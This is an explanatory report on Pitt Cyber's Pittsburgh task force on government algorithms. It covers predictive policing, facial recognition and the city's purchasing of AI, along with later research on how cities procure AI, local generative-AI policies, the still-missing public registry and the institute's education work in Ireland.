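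The other concern was bias in the data. The task force noted that Black and white people in the region use drugs at similar rates, yet police in the city arrested Black adults for drug violations at four times the rate of white adults. A model trained on those arrests would send more officers to Black neighborhoods, where they would make more arrests and so seem to confirm the prediction. The example applies only loosely to Pittsburgh's program, whose model, according to Carnegie Mellon, used 911 calls and reports of crimes with victims, and no racial or demographic data. Still, crime reports depend on who calls the police and which incidents officers record.

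Task force members disagreed about the program's merits, and several found the results compelling, but they all agreed that its secrecy justified suspending it. They knew of no outside review and found no sign that anyone had consulted residents before the program started. The city's websites did not mention it.

In June 2020 the task force asked Mayor Bill Peduto to keep the program suspended. Peduto agreed, and wrote that hot spots might benefit from a social worker or outreach team instead of traditional policing. Residents had proposed something similar at a task force meeting that March. Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020) reported that the program had been paused since December 2019, when Carnegie Mellon's project ended. The task force therefore helped keep the program from restarting but did not shut it down.

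### How to judge the risk

The task force borrowed a risk scale from Gretchen Greene, a researcher who also commented on a draft of its report. Greene defines risk as the likelihood of serious harm through discrimination, inaccuracy, unfairness or lack of explanation. An agency determines the risk level by answering five questions. The table applies these questions to a phone app that detects potholes as people drive and to a score that a judge uses in sentencing.

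| Question | Pothole app | Sentencing score |
|---|---|---|
| How much personal data does it use? | Little or none | Medium to high |
| Can people refuse to take part? | Yes, they must opt in | No, and they may incriminate themselves |
| Does it use race or another protected trait, or a proxy? | No | Race is not an input, but results vary by race |
| What is the worst likely harm? | Little or none | Loss of liberty or property |
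| How hard is it to challenge? | Easy, if people can report potholes another way | Hard |

The scale has no formula for combining the answers, and the task force did not want agencies to follow it rigidly. The scale can lead to mistakes. For example, a pothole app finds damage only where people drive with it running, so streets with fewer users might wait longer for repairs. The table misses this kind of unfairness. The task force suggested asking the public about a system's risk level, which could reveal such problems.

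### What agencies should do

The task force's seven recommendations cover public participation, early notice, outside review, purchasing, a public registry, facial recognition and a later evaluation of the advice.

Suppose the city wanted to buy software that ranks apartment buildings for fire inspections, a use that falls in the middle of Greene's scale. Before deciding to go ahead, officials would publish a notice explaining the software's purpose, the data it used and how it would change the inspectors' work. They would also list the expected benefits, the possible social, racial, economic and privacy harms, and any private funders. Then they would consult residents. A comment form is usually enough for a low-risk system, while a high-risk one calls for forums and direct outreach to the people it would affect most.

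Residents can contribute without knowing how to program. Philadelphia's probation department once used a model that gave 2.6 times as much weight to failing to flag a future violent offender as to wrongly flagging someone else. Officials later changed the ratio so that the model would not label too many people high-risk. How to weigh those two errors is a question of public policy, on which residents may reasonably disagree with the developer.

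Consultation can also fail. Boston's school system asked for public comment on an algorithm for bus routes and school start times, but did not make clear how individual students' schedules would change. Families protested when they found out.

For higher-risk systems, the task force wanted agencies to arrange an independent ethical review, a review of how staff planned and used the system, and an evaluation of its effects. Agencies would plan these well before launch and publish the results. The task force cited Michigan as a cautionary example. An automated system there wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and some lost wages or tax refunds. An independent test before launch might have caught the high error rate.

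The purchasing recommendation was meant to catch systems that nobody had announced. Vendors increasingly include algorithms in software that agencies buy for other reasons, so staff would check every planned purchase for algorithms. In Pittsburgh, contracts go to the city council after an agency has picked a vendor, and the task force wanted the check done before the council saw them. It also advised agencies to insist on the right to audit the software, keep ownership of government data, require proper records and limit the vendor's claims of trade secrecy.

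Once a system was in use, its details would stay on a public registry website, along with a contact at the agency. Libraries could carry printed copies. Some task force members were building a prototype that the city and county could adapt. After a year, governments would assess how well the recommendations were working and revise them.

### Facial recognition and the police

The task force's strongest recommendation was to avoid facial recognition and related systems for the foreseeable future. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition inappropriate for high-risk applications, experts say* (2022) focused on this recommendation. The task force cited a 2018 study in which three commercial systems misclassified the gender of between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. These figures are not rates of false identification, because classifying gender is a different task and easier to test than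 finding one face in a police database. The task force also argued that more accurate software would make surveillance more invasive, in a county that already had more than a thousand networked cameras.

An internal policy had also failed to keep Pittsburgh's police bureau from using facial recognition. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the bureau used a state system known as JNET to match a social media image to a photo in the state's database, and charged the person identified.

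The city council passed an ordinance in September 2020 to regulate the technology, but made an exception for JNET. The task force called the exception troubling because the bureau's own reports showed that it had disciplined officers for misconduct involving JNET nine times in 2019 and four times in 2020. The task force did not say whether any of these cases involved a face search.

### Voluntary advice

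No agency had to follow the task force's recommendations. The task force acknowledged that its approach might fall short and that the public might then want mandatory rules. It also worded some recommendations more mildly in its summaries than in the full report. One heading in the report reads "Require agencies to publish information about algorithmic systems", but the two-page summary omits "require agencies to". The report tells governments to "integrate" algorithmic review into procurement, while its executive summary says only that procurement "could include" such a review.

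The difference matters most for the registry. An agency that publishes information voluntarily can later stop, while requiring publication would take an order from a mayor or county executive, or a vote by a council. Even in the full report, the text is milder than the headings. The text on the registry says that the public "would be well served" by one. The task force did not draft an ordinance or propose a penalty for agencies that did not take part.

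## Research and advice on how governments buy and use AI

The task force could only ask agencies to examine their software. After it reported in 2022, Pitt Cyber began to study how governments buy that software. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask how a system works, set conditions and buy elsewhere if the answers are poor. Pitt Cyber's *AI Governance* describes purchasing as a more immediate route to accountability than legislation, though the institute expects governments will need new rules too.

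Governments buy most of their AI from private companies. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Scholars believe the share is higher in state and local government, where fewer employees can build such tools. Governments have previously used their buying power for social ends, such as supporting minority-owned businesses.

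The task force had wanted staff to check every planned purchase for algorithms. But researchers knew little about how American cities bought AI, so it was hard to say how many systems such a check would identify.

### What city employees described

Schwanke and Silva of Pitt Cyber worked on the study with four researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics adviser. Nari Johnson, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, was the first author, and a Carnegie Mellon seed fund supported the project. The team released the paper in November 2024 and published it in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

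The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in others. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked employees about their jobs, had them walk through a typical AI purchase, and then asked what they found difficult. Two researchers labeled the topics in each transcript, and the team grouped the labels into themes. They also compared the employees' answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates.

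Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. The study is therefore weakest on small governments, which make up most of those around Pittsburgh. The team did not interview vendors or residents. It also kept the cities anonymous, which probably made employees more candid but prevents readers from checking what they said.

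In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals that explains what it needs, and vendors respond. An employee in one city showed the researchers how this worked for an earlier IT purchase. Ten colleagues scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. After choosing a vendor, a city negotiates a contract, which in some places needs the city council's approval.

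A city could ask about AI at any of these steps, but many didn't know what to ask. Their usual software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems. Cities generally assumed the software would do its job correctly, which is a poor assumption for a system that learns from data. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give wrong answers.

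Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### How AI gets in without a review

Many AI tools never go through these steps. Cities let employees make small purchases with a government card, without inviting bids, because they assume the most expensive projects carry the most risk. But price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor, which might then have used that information to improve its models.

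Cities can also get AI through a university partnership or a "piggyback" purchase, in which a city adopts a contract that another government has negotiated. Vendors may also add AI features to software a city already uses.

Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, use a case from New Orleans to show how a system can bypass review:

1. Palantir, a data analysis company, offered the city predictive policing software as a donation.
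2. The city did not treat gifts like purchases. Because no money changed hands, the deal did not trigger the usual requirement for council debate and approval.
3. The police used the software to decide where to send officers. Key officials and council members did not know that the partnership existed.
4. The public learned of it in 2018, and civil rights groups raised the question of racial bias only after the police had put the software to use.

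If Palantir had charged for the software, the council could probably have asked about bias first. Pittsburgh's own hot spot program also began without public consultation.

The 2024 paper concludes that governments acquire most AI outside the formal bidding process. The team did not count purchases, and 19 interviews can't establish what share of AI is acquired this way, but the interviews and handbooks do show that cities acquire some of it this way. This is a problem for reformers because model contract clauses and lists of questions for bidders don't help when there is no negotiation or bidding.

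### When vendors refuse

Even in formal purchases, vendors often cited intellectual property and refused to tell employees how accurate a system was for different demographic groups or whether the vendor would train its models on city data. An IT leader the researchers call Rebecca was able to turn down one vendor that called basic performance figures "proprietary" because her city's policy did not accept that answer. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead despite failing the city's standards.

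Some employees also struggled to interpret the answers they did get. A privacy specialist asked how her department was supposed to know whether a reported accuracy figure was good. Vendors tested products on their own data, so she couldn't easily compare them. After one city bought a gunshot detection system, the vendor didn't provide any evaluations of how well it worked, so the staff had to develop their own measures.

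Employees disagreed about who should do this testing. Several thought it was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues generally preferred that city staff do it, since a vendor has little reason to report bad results, but many cities lack the staff. The researchers therefore doubted that purchasing power alone could protect the public, and raised the possibility of regulating vendors directly.

### Advice for cities and the federal government

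In April 2025 the team turned its findings into a guide for local government employees who had not yet adapted their purchasing rules to AI. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, organize their advice around four questions:

| Question | Suggested steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does your government have an AI governance strategy? | Adopt a policy that says who is responsible, and train expert reviewers | Tempe, Arizona, requires an AI review of every acquisition |
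| Are you aware of, and reviewing, all AI acquisitions? | Build reviews into existing purchasing systems and list the tools already in use | One city added a checkbox for AI to its purchase requests |
| How are you conducting risk assessments? | Use a standard template and involve staff who know the affected communities | Tempe's chief diversity officer helped assess a public safety system |
| Are you engaging the people affected? | Consult more widely when the risk is higher, and publish information about systems | Residents in Long Beach, California, help choose technology for their neighborhoods |

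The second question addresses the main loophole the study found. The guide tells cities to review free and inexpensive tools too, and to write contracts that require vendors to disclose any AI they use. It also says vendors should announce new AI features and let the city opt out of them. To find tools already in use, one city surveyed employees anonymously so they would not fear punishment.

Reviewing every system in full could overwhelm a small IT department, so the guide recommends a quick first check. One method is to ask whether the people affected can opt out and how badly the system could harm them. A program that suggests grammar corrections would need little further attention, while an algorithm that helps decide who gets a government service would need a full review.

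That method comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of governments that San José, California, formed to share AI policies and bargain more effectively with vendors. The coalition opened to all US local governments in March 2024, when it had more than 150 member agencies. The guide borrows several of the coalition's templates, and a San José official commented on a draft. A city that follows Pitt Cyber's guide may therefore end up with a coalition policy, which makes the two groups' influence hard to separate.

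The guide's advice on public participation draws on the task force's report. Many of the cities worried about legal risks, staff time and the difficulty of explaining AI to residents. In response, the guide advises officials to ask their lawyers and purchasing staff where public input is possible, and warns that people are more likely to turn against a useful system if they first hear of it after launch. Consultation can also prevent waste. One city bought a translation system for a particular community, then found that it lacked the right dialect.

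In March 2024, while the team was still interviewing city employees, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked how agencies could buy AI responsibly. The team submitted comments, which Pitt Cyber's *AI Procurement* describes as sharing insights from those interviews. That October, the Biden administration adopted its purchasing memo, with additional requirements for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration later revoked the memo, so any effect the comments had on federal policy was brief. By then, several of the interviewed employees had used the Biden administration's approach as a model for their own cities.

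The interviews themselves may have had more effect. The researchers sent employees educational material afterward and report that these conversations often led cities to join peer networks, change their purchasing practices or even adopt AI policies. Outsiders can't check the researchers' account because the cities are anonymous.

### Small governments and residents

In May and June 2026, Pitt Cyber surveyed government officials in Pennsylvania through the Local Government Academy, a nonprofit. Of those who responded, 81 percent said they had no generative AI policy, and 62 percent of those without one thought it would be valuable.

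Public Source, a nonprofit newsroom in Pittsburgh, reported the results but not the number of respondents. Most respondents served places with 5,000 to 10,000 residents, so the survey covers the kind of government that the interview study largely missed. The survey may understate how many governments have no policy, because officials who have thought about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

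Respondents mentioned privacy, bias, legal problems and the loss of human contact. Schwanke told the newsroom that some governments were telling employees not to use AI at all, which she called "probably counterproductive." The manager of Tarentum, a borough with a small staff, said he might use AI to look for accessibility problems on its website or to compare permit forms with new ordinances.

The academy also offered a webinar on using AI responsibly, but two Pittsburgh city employees, rather than Pitt Cyber, taught it: Chris Belasco, the chief data officer, and Andrew Hayhurst, the senior manager of innovation. An Lewis, who directs an association of local governments in the Mon Valley, said it was the only AI training she had seen for governments in the region.

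Pitt Cyber produced a toolkit and a video for residents, with questions to ask before an agency buys an algorithmic tool. Its *AI Community Resources* also describes a survey by Pitt and Carnegie Mellon researchers of local people's knowledge, opinions and experience of governments' use of algorithms. The toolkit fits the task force's view that residents should have a say before a purchase. But residents can use it only if someone tells them that a purchase is coming, which did not happen in New Orleans.

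### AI policies in Pittsburgh and Allegheny County

Pittsburgh city employees started using tools like ChatGPT before the city had rules for them. The city drafted a policy in October 2023 and updated it in February 2024. That July, Heidi Norman, the city's performance and innovation director, told Public Source that the task force's recommendations had been helpful, but the city declined to release the policy.

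The newsroom obtained it through a public records request. Rich Lord, its managing editor, reported that the policy barred staff from putting private city data into chatbots or using AI in ways that affect residents' rights or safety. Staff also could not ask generative AI "for knowledge," and they had to log any use of AI and disclose it to the audience for the finished work.

Norman's comment is the most direct evidence that the task force influenced the city. She also said the city's internal policy on algorithms focused on making vendors explain what their software does, which closely matches the task force's purchasing advice. She was particularly concerned about bias in software that recommends job applicants.

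The GovAI Coalition probably influenced the rules for chatbots more than the task force did. Pittsburgh had joined the coalition and used its work in writing the policy, whereas the task force had finished its report before ChatGPT existed. But the coalition may not have influenced the first draft, which the city wrote five months before the coalition publicly released its templates. Pittsburgh could have seen early versions of them, or it may have been reacting to what its employees were already doing.

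In 2025 the city updated the policy and recommended Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps employees' inputs within the city's own Microsoft system. By mid-2026 the city still had not published the new version. A spokesperson said it had focused on familiarizing staff with the guidelines, Public Source reported. A consultant was surveying employees about AI, and the city was testing a chatbot to help residents file service requests.

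In July 2024, Allegheny County was blocking generative AI programs on its computers while a working group wrote a policy. Spotlight PA (2025) reported in August 2025 that the county hoped to finish it by the end of the year. By December 2025, the county's *Employment and HR-Related Policies* included a public policy on generative AI.

In July 2026 the county was also writing a manual to explain the rules to staff, and John Fournier, the county manager, expected to release it publicly within a few months. Schwanke, who was now advising the county, had urged both governments to be more open in 2024, so her advice may well have encouraged the county to publish. But the county had set up its working group by then, and Fournier gave his own reason for openness: to win residents' trust.

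### Facial recognition and the missing registry

Pittsburgh restricted facial recognition a year and a half before the task force's report. A September 2020 ordinance, sponsored by then-councilman Corey O'Connor, requires the city to get council approval before acquiring or using facial recognition or predictive policing technology, except in an emergency. Davidson (2020) reported that another councilman, Ricky Burgess, voted for the bill but called it "window dressing" for the Black community.

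Burgess's criticism has some merit because the ordinance exempts the state's JNET system. Public Source also reported in 2026 that police violated bureau policy and city law when they used facial recognition soon after the 2020 protests. The task force may have added to the pressure for an ordinance with its June 2020 letter about predictive policing, but its advice to avoid facial recognition came too late to have prompted one.

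Allegheny County's council took up a similar bill later in 2020, which called for council approval of surveillance technology and an annual public list of what the county had. The sponsor, Bethany Hallam, told Public Source that the ACLU of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon faculty had helped write it. Pitt Cyber was one of several local groups working on these questions.

The institute's influence is easier to judge from the algorithm registry, which the task force asked for in 2022. More than four years later, neither the city nor the county appears to have created one. In July 2026, Schwanke was still recommending a registry so that county residents could learn what AI does and how it affects them.

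Residents lack information about the AI tools that police use. Pittsburgh's Public Safety department did not answer Public Source's questions about which tools the police use or whether a formal policy governs them. Earlier reporting had established that the police use license plate readers and gunshot detectors. Cara Jones, whose company Marinus Analytics makes software for finding trafficking victims, said that Pittsburgh Public Safety had used the software since 2015.

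Jones supports some transparency but warned that too much detail could teach traffickers how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to leave certain technical details out of a registry. But the city could still list a tool's name and general purpose without explaining how to evade it, so the concern is a weaker argument against having a registry at all.

In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) passed bills to create an AI oversight office and a public directory of all the city AI systems the office reviews. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, a registry has depended on officials choosing to build it.

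### Work in Ireland

Pitt Cyber also gives advice abroad. Hickton is a visiting professor at Trinity College Dublin's law school and works with Trinity's ADAPT Centre on the safe and ethical use of AI. Pitt Cyber and ADAPT are partners in Cyber Citizens, a national education program led by a center at University College Dublin, with support from the public funder Research Ireland. Hickton co-leads the part of the program for elected representatives and public officials. Another part is for schools, families and libraries.

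On October 6, 2026, he gave evidence to the Irish parliament's committee on AI. According to ADAPT, he talked about protecting vulnerable people from AI-enabled fraud, keeping gaps in AI access and skills from widening, and preparing for disruption at work. He argued that technology alone would not make a country resilient, and that people and institutions also needed the knowledge to anticipate and respond to change.

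These subjects are closer to Pitt Cyber's public education work than to its research on purchasing. Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union at the time, and Hickton told the committee that this gave the country a chance to learn from others' experience and address new harms early. He offered to keep sharing what Cyber Citizens learned.
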